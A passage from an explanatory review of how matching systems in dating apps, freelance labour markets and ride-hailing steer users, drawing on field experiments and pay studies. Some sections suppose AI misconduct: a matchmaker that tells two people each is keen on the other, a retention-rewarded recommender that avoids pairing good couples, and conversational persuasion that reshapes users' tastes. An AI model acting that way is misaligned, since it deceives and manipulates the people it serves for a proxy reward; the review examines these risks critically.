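The women who were recommended most often under the old system help explain this. The top 0.1% received 4.6% of all recommendations in Kanto before the trial. They liked men back unusually often, but their matches led to an exchange of messages only about a third as often as other women's did. When Sekiya and colleagues excluded this group, effective dates rose slightly and messages did not change. But the cap was meant to affect these women, so the result without them covers only the rest of the market. Sekiya and colleagues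 also acknowledge that their tests of statistical significance are only suggestive, because the trial had just one treated area and one comparison area.

The old system kept recommending women who liked back readily but rarely talked, because it was designed to maximise matches and a match required only two likes. If such a system could also influence users, it would be rewarded for making more of them behave this way. Rewarding a system for likes would encourage it to make men less selective, whether or not women replied, while rewarding it for messages would encourage it to keep people talking, even if they never met.

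A system rewarded for retention could earn more reward by avoiding matches that produce successful couples. In the dating data that Kishimoto and colleagues used, a user who logged in during February 2025 counted as retained if they logged in again in March. Two people who met in February and deleted the app counted as two losses, just like two people who gave up in frustration. In a simulation with invented users, the researchers' system retained more users than a system that maximised matches, but made only about 70% as many matches.

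This system can't selectively avoid introducing people who would make good couples, because it predicts retention from a user's characteristics and number of matches, without considering whom the matches are with. A system that predicted retention for each pair could learn that certain pairs tend to leave together and stop introducing them, even without data on why they left.

*MODE* gives each user the list that is best for them, given everyone else's lists. Users can see their own list but not how other people's lists affect their chances, so they become dissatisfied when their own list is poor. CoupLink's cap, by contrast, sometimes gives a man a worse list so that other people can do better.

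### AI matchmakers that make the introduction

Several companies now offer, or plan to offer, AI that chooses a partner instead of presenting a long list. One of them, Known, begins with a voice interview. South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) describes how Marie Lansley, who lives in San Francisco, talked to Known's AI for about 15 minutes about her upbringing, education, personality and past relationships, and whether she wanted something serious. Weeks later it offered her one match, with a written summary of why the two might be compatible. She didn't want to pay the $15 it would have cost to meet him, and he wasn't her type.

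Overtone, started by Hinge founder Justin McLeod, also relies on voice. According to SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)* (2026), the company promised "highly curated introductions" without profiles, feeds or many simultaneous chats, and planned to launch in selected places later in 2026. It had raised $18 million from investors including Match Group, so Match Group would profit if Overtone replaced some of its own apps.

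The older apps have mostly added AI and other features to their existing products. Hinge's AI suggests ways to start a conversation, and since July its users have been able to add comments, photos and recordings from friends to their profiles. Tinder has added a tab for in-person events. Grindr's Edge, a $120-a-month tier that recommends dates, is closer to a matchmaker. Its price reflects Grindr's reliance on subscriptions. Fewer than 10% of Grindr's users pay for one, but they bring in more than 80% of its revenue, according to Marketplace.

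Known earns $15 when someone agrees to a date, so it has no reason to keep that person waiting, but it does have a reason to make each introduction sound appealing. It could also earn more from ten disappointing first dates than from one that leads to marriage, unless disappointed users stop paying. A monthly subscription like Edge still gives the company a reason to prolong the search, because it earns more the longer its customers stay. The interviews are meant to improve predictions of fit. In Antler and colleagues' model, such improvements lower a monopolist's profits, but a new company trying to win customers from established apps has more reason to make them.

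### Persuading two people in private

A ranked list can influence people through its order, its labels and whom it leaves out. An AI that talks to users can do all of this and also find out why someone is hesitating. If Aya says the man is too old, the AI can tell her that he would suit her, which raises *p*, her estimate of the chance that he would. It can suggest a quick coffee, which lowers *c*, how much she would lose from a bad date. Or it can suggest that she has been looking for the wrong things and should care more about steadiness. If that persuades her, she may place a higher value, *g*, on a man who suits her, which would be a change of taste.

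The matchmaker can also influence how selective a user is. A user who receives a single introduction every few weeks knows less about who else is available than one who sees a hundred profiles. She has to rely largely on the matchmaker's description of her prospects, which she can't easily check.

A matchmaker that talks to both people could also tell them something false that then becomes true. Suppose Aya and Ken would each agree to meet only if they thought the other was keen, and at first neither is. The matchmaker tells each of them that the other is interested, and both agree to meet. By the time they meet, both statements have become true. Neither has any reason to suspect a lie, and discussing what they were told would probably reassure them. OkCupid, by contrast, showed both people the same false score, which couldn't be tailored to either person's doubts.

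These methods may not work well. The summary that Known wrote for Lansley did not interest her, and people learn a lot about each other once they meet. But a matchmaker that holds thousands of these conversations can learn which arguments lead to dates and use a different one with each person.

No published study appears to have measured whether AI matchmakers change their users' tastes. Research on these systems focuses on predicting compatibility. In *Love First, Know Later* (2025), language models play the two people in a simulated date, and another model rates the conversation from each person's point of view and from an outsider's. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the resulting matches approach the best stable matching as the simulated people become more accurate, but it takes people's real preferences as given. If the matchmaker first spends 15 minutes discussing what someone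 wants, it may change the preferences that the simulation is supposed to predict.

Experiments on AI persuasion in other settings measure what people choose. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants talked to an AI that tried to persuade them in one of three scenarios, including a donation and a hotel recommendation. Some had first done an exercise in which they played a language model in training. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower for this group than for the others (*p* = 0.045). Learning how such systems work may offer some protection, but the experiment involved only one person's decision at a time, while a dating matchmaker can try to persuade both people over several weeks.

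## Recommendations and guarantees in online labour markets

Online labour markets record more of what follows an introduction than dating apps do, including what pay a worker asks for, whom the employer hires, how many hours the job lasts and whether the employer hires the same person again. Economists have used these records to run large experiments on both sides of the market, and found that a platform can redirect hiring cheaply, mostly by changing what people believe or which options they see.

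### A guarantee that moved hiring without increasing it

*Steering in Online Markets* (Barach, Golden and Horton, 2019) reports two experiments on a platform where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming and data entry. (Golden and Horton had worked for the company and held equity in it.) An employer posts a job, workers apply and name an hourly rate, and the employer chooses among them. Nearly 15% of employers reported a somewhat negative experience, and the company suspected that some jobs went unfilled because employers risked paying for poor work.

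A model trained on the platform's past data gave each application a score between 0 and 1, based on the worker's experience, their fit with the job and the rate they asked for. From November 2013 to August 2014, the company showed a randomly chosen group of employers a badge on applicants who scored above 0.5, and showed the other employers no badges. The badge meant that the company would refund the first two weeks' pay if the employer was unhappy. Both groups saw applicants in the same order, and workers didn't know about the test, so they could not raise their rates in response. The sample covered 36,264 job openings and just over a million applications.

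The guarantee did not noticeably increase hiring. Employers who saw no badges filled 36.2% of openings, and the badges raised this by 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 1.6). Employers who had said they would pay more for quality may have been an exception, since their hiring rate rose from about 30% to 34%. Total pay per job did not rise in any group.

But the badges changed who got the work. Workers usually applied to many jobs, so Barach and colleagues could compare the same worker's applications. Without badges, an application that scored above the cutoff was about 0.5 percentage points more likely to succeed than one that scored below it. With badges, the gap was nearly 0.9 points. These numbers are small because each opening attracted about 29 applications. A worker with a badge could ask for about 16% more pay and be just as attractive to employers. Workers without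 badges did slightly worse when their competitors had them.

### Why a recommendation did about as well as a refund

A guarantee offers an employer a possible refund. The employer can also infer that the company expects the workers it backs to succeed, because the company loses money if they fail.

Suppose half of all applicants succeed 90% of the time, the other half succeed 60% of the time, and employers can't tell them apart. The average success rate is 75%. If the company backs 80% of the better applicants and 30% of the weaker ones with a badge, applicants with a badge succeed 82% of the time and those without one 67%. This gives an employer who was going to hire anyway a good reason to choose someone with a badge, but an employer who was not going to hire needs a larger improvement to change their mind.

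The refund should make a badge even more valuable. If success is worth 1 to the employer and the job pays 0.5, hiring an average applicant is worth 0.25. Learning that the company backs an applicant raises this to 0.32, and the refund adds another 0.09.

The company ran a second experiment to separate the two effects, using 14,232 openings in July and August 2014. Some employers saw the guarantee, while others saw the same kinds of applicants marked as "recommended", with no refund. The two labels had almost the same effect on an applicant's chance of being hired. In both groups, about 59% of the workers hired had scored above the cutoff. Barach and colleagues conclude that employers valued the guarantee as information about workers, and that the refund mattered little.

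That is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. The difference between the labels had a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, and the badge's entire effect in the first experiment was only about 0.4 points, so the guarantee could have been somewhat more effective. The company had also changed the page so that employers at first saw only applicants who qualified for a label. About 41% of hires scored below the cutoff, so many employers must have opened the full list, but the new default view could still have steered hiring regardless of what the label said. The second experiment also had no group without labels.

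A badge also draws attention, so employers might choose a marked applicant because they notice that person first, without inferring anything about quality. Putting a meaningless mark on random applicants would help distinguish the two explanations. Neither explanation requires employers' tastes to change, and employers already favoured high-scoring applicants when they saw no badges.

### Would employers notice bad advice?

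After the experiments, the company stopped offering guarantees and kept the recommendations. A trusted platform can apparently redirect hiring without paying to do so. Barach and colleagues suggest that employers trusted this platform because it could observe the whole market and earned money whichever worker they chose. If employers thought a platform was competent but self-interested, they would have reason to discount its recommendations and value only the refund.

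Barach and colleagues warn that a platform could lose this trust by serving its own interests, but their experiments could not show how quickly that would happen. The badges went to workers the model rated highly, so employers did not receive deliberately bad advice. The analysis also covered only each employer's first job opening after joining the experiment, so it did not test whether a disappointing hire made employers ignore the next badge.

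The results even suggest that employers might be slow to notice if they hired slightly worse workers, because hiring better-scored ones barely changed their satisfaction. In the first experiment, the badges moved hiring towards workers with higher scores, but public ratings averaged about 4.73 in both groups. Employers hired the same worker again in 14.0% of cases without the guarantee and 14.3% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Satisfaction may have barely changed partly because the better workers also charged more.

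A direct test would give one group of employers recommendations that favour the company's revenue and another group recommendations that favour a good match, then track how often each group follows later advice. The test would need to run long enough for employers to hire several times.

In a field experiment by Bana and Boudreau, telling people that a job recommendation came from an algorithm made them less interested in the job on average, though the effect depended on their field of training. Some may have distrusted the algorithm, and others may have been responding sensibly to how AI affects competition for jobs.

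### Helping employers find workers

The badges appeared on people who had already applied. Recommending workers for employers to invite can bring in new applicants, and seems to increase hiring. In June 2011, the online labour market oDesk began showing some new employers about six recommended workers as soon as they posted a job. According to an early draft of the study, *Computer-Mediated Matchmaking* (Horton, 2012), the algorithm selected for relevant skills, good records and signs that workers were available, such as having just finished a project. Employers could invite any of them or close the window and search as usual.

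Horton (2017), in *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations*, reports that employers with technical jobs who received recommendations were 20% more likely to fill them. The effect was strongest for jobs that would otherwise have attracted few applicants. Horton found no sign that recommended workers displaced other applicants. In the draft, employers with technical jobs also hired more people who had applied on their own, apparently because they screened applicants more carefully. Recommendations had no effect on hiring for non-technical jobs.

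The workers whom employers invited because of the recommendations were statistically indistinguishable from those employers usually found themselves. If the recommendations had changed the kind of worker employers wanted, the new invitations should have gone to a different kind of worker. The algorithm seems instead to have saved employers the trouble of searching for people they already wanted.

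### Telling workers what employers will pay for

A platform can also influence workers by telling them about employers. Horton, Johari and Kircher (2024), in *Sorting through Cheap Talk*, studied this in a 2013 experiment with 50,877 employers. When posting a job, each employer had to say whether they wanted an entry-level worker at the lowest rates, an intermediate worker, or an expert they would pay more for. The platform showed workers some of these answers and hid others.

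Employers might have given different answers if they knew workers would see them. To check, the platform told some employers in advance whether it would show their answer. Their choices did not differ detectably (*p* = 0.17). Other employers answered without knowing, and the platform then decided at random whether to show the answer. Among these employers, showing the answer changed both who applied and what they asked for:

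| Employer asked for | Change in applicants' past earnings | Change in hourly rate requested |
|---|---|---|
| Entry level | −18% | −13% |
| Intermediate | +5% | +4% |
| Expert | +7% | +10% |

Part of the change in rates came from different workers applying. But the same worker also asked for about 10% less from an employer shown to want entry-level help, and about 7% more from one shown to want an expert. Employers had already given their answers when the platform chose at random whether to show those answers, so differences in what employers wanted cannot explain this. Workers adjusted their applications to what they had learned about the employer.

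Employers who wanted entry-level workers received noticeably fewer applications when the platform showed workers this preference. Overall, the number of hires did not detectably change, but workers put in 4.6% more hours and total pay rose by 2.7%, which suggests the matches were better. Some of the effects may be specific to a partial trial, however. Workers saw jobs with and without a visible preference side by side, so applications lost by one kind of job could have gone to the other.

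After the experiment, the platform showed every employer's answer, and the share of employers asking for experts stayed roughly constant. This gives no sign that the labels changed what employers wanted, although changes by individual employers could have cancelled out.

These labels worked because employers wrote them and mostly seemed to mean them. If a platform wrote the labels itself and earned a percentage of pay, it would have a reason to exaggerate how much employers were willing to spend. The exaggeration could change behaviour for as long as people believed it, as OkCupid's false compatibility scores did. But workers who asked for too much would lose jobs, and the platform would lose its fee on those jobs.

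### Widening a jobseeker's search

Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019), in *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost*, invited 300 unemployed people in Edinburgh to search for real jobs in a computer laboratory once a week for 12 weeks. Everyone used an ordinary search page for the first three weeks. Half were then offered a page that suggested other occupations, based on which occupations people in their target occupation commonly moved to and which jobs required similar skills. This group could also see where competition for jobs was lower, and could return to the ordinary page at any time.

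The advice broadened the range of occupations in the jobs people saw by 0.2 standard deviations, about as much as three months of unemployment would have. They also applied more broadly and got 44% more interviews. Most of this gain came from people who had been searching narrowly, especially those unemployed for more than 80 days. The study found no sign that more people got jobs, but it was too small to detect a realistic increase.

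Belot and colleagues explain the pattern through learning. Suppose a former bank clerk thinks an application has a 20% chance of leading to an interview if it is for another clerk job, and an 8% chance if it is for an administrator job. Advice that clerks often do well as administrators raises the second estimate to 12%, but the clerk still applies for clerk jobs. After several months of rejections, the first estimate has fallen to 10%, so the same advice now leads the clerk to apply for administrator jobs.

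People who had been searching broadly narrowed their search after receiving the advice. This fits the same explanation, because they could infer that the occupations left off the list suited them less. A general increase in taste for variety would not produce this result. Still, nobody measured which work the participants would have wanted if they had known their chances in every occupation, so some change of taste remains possible.

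Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot measured effects on employment in a much larger trial of personalised recommendations on Sweden's largest online job board. Employment was 0.6% higher among jobseekers in the six months after they first saw recommendations. Recommending a particular vacancy made a jobseeker 5% more likely to work at that workplace, which would raise a chance of 1 in 1,000 to 1.05 in 1,000. The effects were larger for unemployed and less-educated people, and the results suggest that recommendations outside a person's usual occupation helped more. The researchers randomised both jobseekers and vacancies to test whether recommendations sent too many people after the same jobs, and found limited congestion. As with oDesk's recommendations, people may simply have seen vacancies they would otherwise have missed.

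More applications or hires don't necessarily make jobseekers better off. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, model the value of showing someone a vacancy as

*p* × σ × ln(1 + e^(Δ/σ))

where *p* is the chance that an application succeeds and Δ measures how far the job's expected appeal exceeds the minimum that would make applying worthwhile. Individual tastes vary around that expected appeal, and σ sets how much. With σ at 1, a vacancy with Δ = 1 and a 10% chance of success attracts applications from 73% of the people who see it, and showing it is worth 0.13. A vacancy with Δ = 0 and a 30% chance attracts only 50%, but showing it is worth 0.21. A system that ranks vacancies by applications would put the wrong one first.

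In two field experiments that Bied and colleagues ran with the French public employment service, ranking jobs by predicted applications performed much better than the service's existing methods and only somewhat worse than a ranking designed to approximate the best one. But the model treats tastes as fixed and assumes that jobseekers know their chances. If a system could raise applications by making people overestimate those chances, it would be rewarded for directing them to jobs they could not get.

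### Favourite lists for short shifts

Some platforms also influence what people see later. Timee, Japan's largest platform for short, one-off shifts, lets workers save a type of job from a particular firm to their favourites. When the firm posts a new shift of that type, Timee notifies everyone who has saved it.

In *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists*, Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026) found that recommending the jobs workers were most likely to save could waste much of workers' attention on popular jobs with few open shifts, while firms that needed workers went unseen. Their alternative controls how often each job appears based on how many shifts the firm has been posting and how many remain unfilled. In simulations based on Timee's data, 57.6% of active jobseekers found a shift in each round under the ordinary system. Fixed limits on exposure raised this to 64.2%, and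 the adjustable system raised it to 70.0%.

Timee ran the new system in Aomori prefecture from 12 January to 11 February 2026 and kept the old one in neighbouring Iwate for comparison. Matches increased. Fewer active jobs had very little exposure, so firms that the old system had neglected gained most directly. Workers saved about as many jobs per day as before, but each recommendation was more likely to lead to a save, and each saved job was more likely to lead to a match. The average number of workers who had saved each job did not detectably change, nor did the share of shifts filled. Sekiya and colleagues attribute this to the short trial, since lists of favourites build up slowly. With only one prefecture in each group, a local change in demand for workers could also have affected the results.

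It is less clear why workers became more likely to save a recommended job. Sekiya and colleagues credit greater variety, because the new system showed people the same job less often. But the estimated effect grew when they controlled for repeat viewing, and it should have shrunk if less repetition explained the improvement.

The trial provides no evidence that workers came to prefer different work, but it shows another way a change in behaviour can outlast a recommendation. A worker who saves a restaurant job in January may still receive notifications about it in March and keep taking shifts there, even if the recommender has stopped promoting it. A test for a lasting change in preferences would first have to clear or equalise workers' lists of saved jobs.

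### What a platform gains by steering, and what a guarantee changes

A platform has a reason to steer users towards particular matches whenever those matches earn it more than others. Barach and colleagues note in their slides that a platform's fee can differ between workers, as can the cost of customer service, and that one bad experience can reduce business for everyone else on the platform. Bar-Isaac and Shelegia note that marketplaces may charge sellers for directing buyers towards them. Paid promotion can also be useful. In *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets*, Filippas, Horton and colleagues (2025) present it as a possible way for keen jobseekers to stand out now that AI tools have made it so easy to apply for jobs.

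A percentage fee gives the platform an incentive to favour expensive workers. Suppose it takes 10% of pay and can recommend either of two workers for a short job. Ana charges $1,000 and satisfies employers 90% of the time. Ben charges $1,500 and satisfies them 70% of the time. The platform earns $100 if the employer hires Ana and $150 if the employer hires Ben.

A money-back guarantee reverses this preference. If *w* is the worker's pay, *p* the chance that the employer is satisfied and τ the platform's share, its expected income after refunds is

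τ*w* − (1 − *p*)*w*

This is zero for Ana and −$300 for Ben. The platform still earns more from recommending Ana as long as more than one in seven dissatisfied employers claim a refund.

The same formula shows why a company might not offer a guarantee voluntarily. The company collects a fraction of the pay as its fee but refunds the full amount. Using a simple model, Barach and colleagues calculate that a guarantee would pay for itself on a platform with a 10% fee only if the number of transactions were extremely responsive to price, with an elasticity above 10. In the first experiment, the company refunded about $110,000 to some 600 employers without a detectable increase in hiring. Since a plain recommendation seemed to steer employers just as well, the company had little commercial reason to keep offering the guarantee.

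This kind of guarantee also protects only employers, who get a refund if they dislike the work. A worker who ends up with an unreasonable employer gets nothing. The platform can also avoid refunds by backing only workers with long records. In the experiment, the workers who qualified had completed more than twice as many past jobs as the others, although a separate model also let some promising newcomers qualify.

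A refund penalises the platform for dissatisfied employers, which isn't quite the same as penalising it for bad matches. Suppose the platform could persuade employers to expect less of Ana, or to care more about the qualities she has, so that 95% were satisfied instead of 90%. If every dissatisfied employer claimed a refund, this would save the platform an average of $50 per job, half its fee, without any improvement in her work. Without the guarantee, it would earn the same $100 per job whether or not the employer was satisfied.

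## Dispatch, pay and nudges in ride-hailing

A ride-hailing company usually picks one driver for each passenger, whereas a freelance marketplace can recommend a worker but leaves the choice to the employer. The ride-hailing company usually also sets the fare and the driver's pay, so passengers and drivers decide little except whether to accept. Some companies make these matches with reinforcement learning that plans hours ahead. The systems they have described publicly learn where cars will be needed but cannot represent a change in what drivers or passengers want. Companies influence drivers mainly through pay, bonuses, messages and the threat of losing work.

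### How a dispatcher learns what a place is worth

Sending the nearest free driver to each passenger can waste time. Suppose driver A is three minutes from a passenger and driver B is two minutes away, so the company sends B. Then a second passenger, ten minutes from A and five from B, asks for a ride. Sending A brings the total pickup time to 12 minutes, but it would have been 8 if A had gone to the first passenger and B to the second. Lyft therefore collects requests for a few seconds and assigns drivers to them together, as Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*.

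That still ignores where each trip leaves the driver. In 2021, Lyft added a running estimate of how much an average driver who is free at a given place and time will earn over the following hours. If one driver who logs on in Oakland at 7 a.m. goes on to earn $300, and another earns $150, the value of being there at that time is $225. The score for giving a driver a trip is

*r* + (1 − *p*) × (γᵈ × *V*(destination) − *V*(here))

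where *r* is the expected fare, *p* the chance of a cancellation, *V* the value of a place at the relevant time, *d* the length of the trip and γ a discount factor.

Suppose Nadia is the only free driver in Oakland at 7 a.m., when a free driver there can expect to earn $225. One passenger wants a $45 trip to San Francisco, where a driver arriving at 7:40 can expect to earn another $230. Another wants a $55 trip to a quiet suburb, where a driver can expect to earn another $180. Ignoring discounting and cancellations, the San Francisco trip scores 45 + 230 − 225 = 50 and the suburban trip scores 55 + 180 − 225 = 10. The system sends Nadia to San Francisco, although the suburban trip pays more now.

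The system then moves its estimate for the starting point by a fraction of the score. With a learning rate of 0.1, Nadia's trip would raise the value of Oakland at 7 a.m. from $225 to $230. An idle driver brings in no fare, which lowers the estimate. The system updates continuously, so its estimates can adjust to unusual conditions. In Miami, they rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and returned to that level several days later.

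*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar method used by the Chinese company DiDi. Its dispatcher multiplies the score of each driver-passenger pair by the predicted chance that they will complete the trip. It also discards pairs whose chance is too low, because a cancelled match wastes the driver's trip to the pickup. The system learns the cutoff by trial and error, using results such as drivers' total income and the share of requests that end in a completed trip.

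### Testing a dispatcher by switching it on and off

Lyft tested its new method by switching the whole market back and forth between it and the old one for weeks in 2021. Assigning half the drivers to the new method wouldn't have worked, because all drivers share the same streets and passengers. If the new method put cars in better places, drivers still on the old one would have benefited too. Lyft chose the order at random in the first week and reversed it in the second, so that each method ran at the same times of day. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch, so each period had to last more than four hours.

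The share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%. Passengers cancelled 3% less often and gave 1% more five-star ratings, and Lyft estimated that the change would add over $30 million a year in revenue. Azagirre and colleagues say that drivers gained opportunities to earn more, but the results they list include no figure for drivers' pay.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, DiDi alternated its old and new dispatchers every three hours in five cities for two weeks. Drivers' income rose by about 1.3% on average with the new dispatcher. Most of the gain came from the larger cities, while results in the smallest were flat or slightly negative. DiDi later made the new dispatcher its main one in a large international market, where Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues estimate improvements of up to 5.3% in major performance measures.

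These designs suit a dispatcher that moves cars, but they are poor at detecting a lasting change in taste. If the new system had made Nadia like airport trips more, she would still have liked them more when the old system came back on. The change would then have affected both sets of hours, so comparing them would have hidden it.

### What the dispatcher can and cannot try to change

Lyft's learner receives the fare as its reward when a driver takes a trip, and nothing when the driver is idle. It plans over hours, and a long planning horizon can give a learner an incentive to influence people's preferences. But Lyft's model describes a driver's situation only by place, time and local supply and demand. It doesn't include the possibility that taking one trip makes a driver more willing to take similar ones, so the learner can plan where drivers go but can't plan to change their preferences.

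DiDi's dispatcher uses records of past trips to predict how people will respond, and it treats those predictions as fixed when it chooses a match. Retraining on new records would pick up any change in drivers' habits. DiDi also averages recent fares before the dispatcher learns from them, to reduce the effect of temporary price changes and bonuses on its estimates. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues regard these price changes and bonuses as noise, but an attempt to influence drivers would probably work through them.

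Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach*, describe a later DiDi system that trains one learner both to predict behaviour and to assign orders. They report that it beats other methods on tests built from DiDi's data. Combining the tasks doesn't give the system a goal of changing anyone, but it could make the company's beliefs about drivers' willingness to accept orders harder to audit, because there is no longer a separate prediction to inspect.

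Lyft uses other algorithms to allocate bonuses to drivers and coupons to passengers. Training one of these to increase drivers' hours over several months would reward influencing drivers much more strongly than training a dispatcher only to position cars. Azagirre and colleagues mention these systems but don't describe how they learn.

### Bonuses, goals and messages

In 2017, The New York Times reported that Uber's app told drivers who tried to log off how close they were to an earnings goal. The company also offered drivers their next trip before the current one had ended, which is called forward dispatch. Lyft often does this too, according to Azagirre and colleagues. Forward dispatch reduces waiting, but a driver who wants to stop has to turn down a trip that has already been offered.

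Bonuses and nudges work differently, but either can keep a driver working without weakening her wish to go home. Suppose Nadia expects to earn $20 in the next hour and going home now is worth $25 to her, so she stops. If the company offers her $10 for three more trips in that hour, working is worth $30 and she carries on for the extra pay. If the app instead tells her that she is $10 short of $200 for the day, it adds no money, but she may still carry on because she already liked reaching round numbers or because she takes the message as a sign that a good trip is coming.

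Drivers also act on what they fear the company will do. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes Human Rights Watch research in a dozen countries, in which drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. In a log of accepted trips, these unwanted rides would look the same as rides the drivers had come to like.

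Fear of being penalised for rejecting trips can change which trips drivers accept, even if the fear is mistaken. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led study of Uber, one British driver said that when no trips arrived, he wondered whether the system was ignoring him because he had just rejected two, and felt he had better accept the next one whether it suited him or not. The study also cites Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark's argument that Uber controls drivers partly by knowing more than they do. A driver who cannot see how Uber assigns trips has no easy way to find out whether refusing one carries a penalty.

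### Pay that changes from trip to trip

Uber used to calculate British fares from time and distance and keep a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it began to set the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Both now depend on the trip's locations and time, the chance that the driver or passenger will cancel, and other factors that Uber has not disclosed. Uber also stopped showing drivers what their passengers paid.

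Binns and colleagues reconstructed the effects from records that 258 drivers had obtained from Uber under data protection law. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, and chose what to measure after discussions with drivers.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for trips | £22.20 | £19.06 |
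| Hourly pay, counting only time on trips and on the way to them | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's income per hour of driving, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the years before and after the change, adjusting for inflation but without deducting drivers' costs. The last row compares January 2020 to February 2022 with March 2023 to October 2024. Hourly pay fell by 14% when waiting time counts as work but by only 3% when it doesn't, so most of the fall came from longer waits. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

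An Uber spokesman had earlier rejected press reports that the company took as much as 47% of fares, saying that this was not true of weekly averages and that its share had been stable for many years. The study partly supports the company, since Uber's mean share was still 25%. The mean and the median can differ because Uber takes much less from some drivers than from others. If it takes 30% from two drivers and 15% from a third, the mean is 25% but the median is 30%. Uber also took a higher share of the fare on expensive trips, so its income per hour could rise while its mean share stayed the same.

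Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of the new pricing. Demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed, and drivers who had experienced problems with Uber may have been more likely to volunteer their records.

The study also tested whether drivers' experience had stopped being useful, by training a statistical model on one year's trips and using it to predict pay in another. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023. This suggests that drivers' old rules of thumb had failed, but the evidence is mixed because a model trained on 2017 trips still scored 0.79 for 2023. A model trained on 2023 then scored 0.89 for 2024, so drivers could probably learn the new pattern in time.

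None of this shows that Uber offers two drivers different pay for the same trip because of what it knows about them. But a company that could predict the lowest pay each driver would accept would have a reason to offer no more. Suppose a passenger pays $18 for a trip that Nadia will accept for $12 but not for $10. If the company pays her $12, it keeps $6. If weeks of poor offers led her to expect nothing better and she began to accept $10, it would keep $8. Her threshold would have fallen for the same reason that Aya's fell when the dating app introduced her to less suitable men, but she would still want the extra $2 as much as before.

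Because the company sets the two prices separately, it can also gain from either side alone. It earns another dollar if the passenger agrees to pay a dollar more or the driver agrees to accept a dollar less. On a dating app, persuading one person doesn't produce a match if the other still refuses.

### Surge prices and waiting passengers

When requests outnumber free drivers, ride-hailing companies raise fares, which they call surge pricing. Some passengers wait or travel another way, leaving the cars for those willing to pay more, and the higher pay draws drivers to the area. A passenger who would pay up to $20 to get home declines a $25 fare and accepts an $18 fare half an hour later, though the passenger's preferences haven't changed.

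Surge pricing also affects how long people wait. When Uber's surge system failed in New York on New Year's Eve in 2014, waiting times rose sharply and the share of requests that ended in a ride fell, according to a case study cited in *Spatio-Temporal Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms* (Ma, Fang and Parkes, 2018). Long waits can lead to even longer ones, because a driver who is far away spends more time reaching the passenger and serves fewer people, which leaves fewer cars free.

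Azagirre and colleagues recognise that these experiences can affect later demand. A temporary price rise may make some passengers avoid Lyft in future, and a longer wait for a match can make them anxious or lead them to consider alternatives. A passenger who gives up on the app after three evenings of high fares has probably come to expect them. If reliable news of lower fares brought the passenger back, the experience had changed their beliefs about fares rather than their preferences.

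### What would count as a change in taste

A model of travel subsidies offers a simple way to separate a response to a bonus from a change that outlasts it. In *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), an authority pays people to choose a greener option, such as public transport over driving. The probability that someone chooses it is

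1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b* + *y*)/θ))

where *a* is the value of the greener option to that person, *b* the combined value of the alternatives, *y* the subsidy and θ the amount of randomness in their choices. Suppose *a* − *b* is −2 and θ is 1. Without a subsidy, the person takes public transport 12% of the time. A subsidy of 2 raises this to 50%, and ending it brings the rate back to 12%. If the rate settled at 27% instead, *a* − *b* would seem to have risen to −1.

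Araldo and colleagues rule out that last case by assuming that *a* and *b* stay the same. They focus on people who imitate someone harder to persuade to get a larger subsidy. These people have to keep making choices they don't really want while the authority studies their behaviour, which limits their gain.

A ride-hailing company could run a similar test on its drivers. It could pay a randomly chosen group extra for late-night trips for three months, then stop and compare the group's late-night hours with other drivers'. If the group still worked more late-night hours, the company would have to rule out the same explanations as in Aya's case: drivers may have learned where to find passengers at night, and the dispatcher may have learned to offer them more late trips. Some drivers may also have leased a better car because of the bonus and now need the income.

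Even a habit that passed these checks might not be a change in taste. A driver can keep working late on Fridays out of routine but still choose to spend Fridays at home if asked to plan next month's hours at equal pay. The dispatch tests at Lyft and DiDi and the study of Uber's pay didn't follow drivers after a bonus ended, so they can't show whether bonuses create lasting habits.

### Making it worthwhile to accept

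A company can instead design pay so that accepting trips is in drivers' interest. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019) sets out the theory behind a change Uber made to surge pay. (Nazerzadeh also worked at Uber.) Under the old, multiplicative method, a driver in a busy area might see "1.6x" on the map, meaning every trip from there paid 60% more than usual. Under the new, additive method, the driver might see "$7.8", a fixed sum added to each trip.

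The multiplicative method encourages drivers to refuse short trips during a surge. Suppose ordinary trips pay $1 a minute and there is always another one available. The surge will end in eight minutes, and the app offers Nadia a ten-minute trip. If she refuses, she will get a 40-minute trip in five minutes' time, just before the surge ends. Over the next 45 minutes she would earn:

| Surge method | Accept the short trip | Wait for the long trip |
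|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times normal pay | 16 + 35 = $51 | 64 = $64 |
| $7.80 added to each trip | 17.80 + 35 = $52.80 | 47.80 = $47.80 |

With the multiplier, Nadia gains $13 by refusing, because a long trip lets her keep earning the surge rate after the surge has ended. Refusing still earns her more on average if the chance of getting a long trip is above about 46%. With the fixed sum, she earns more by accepting.

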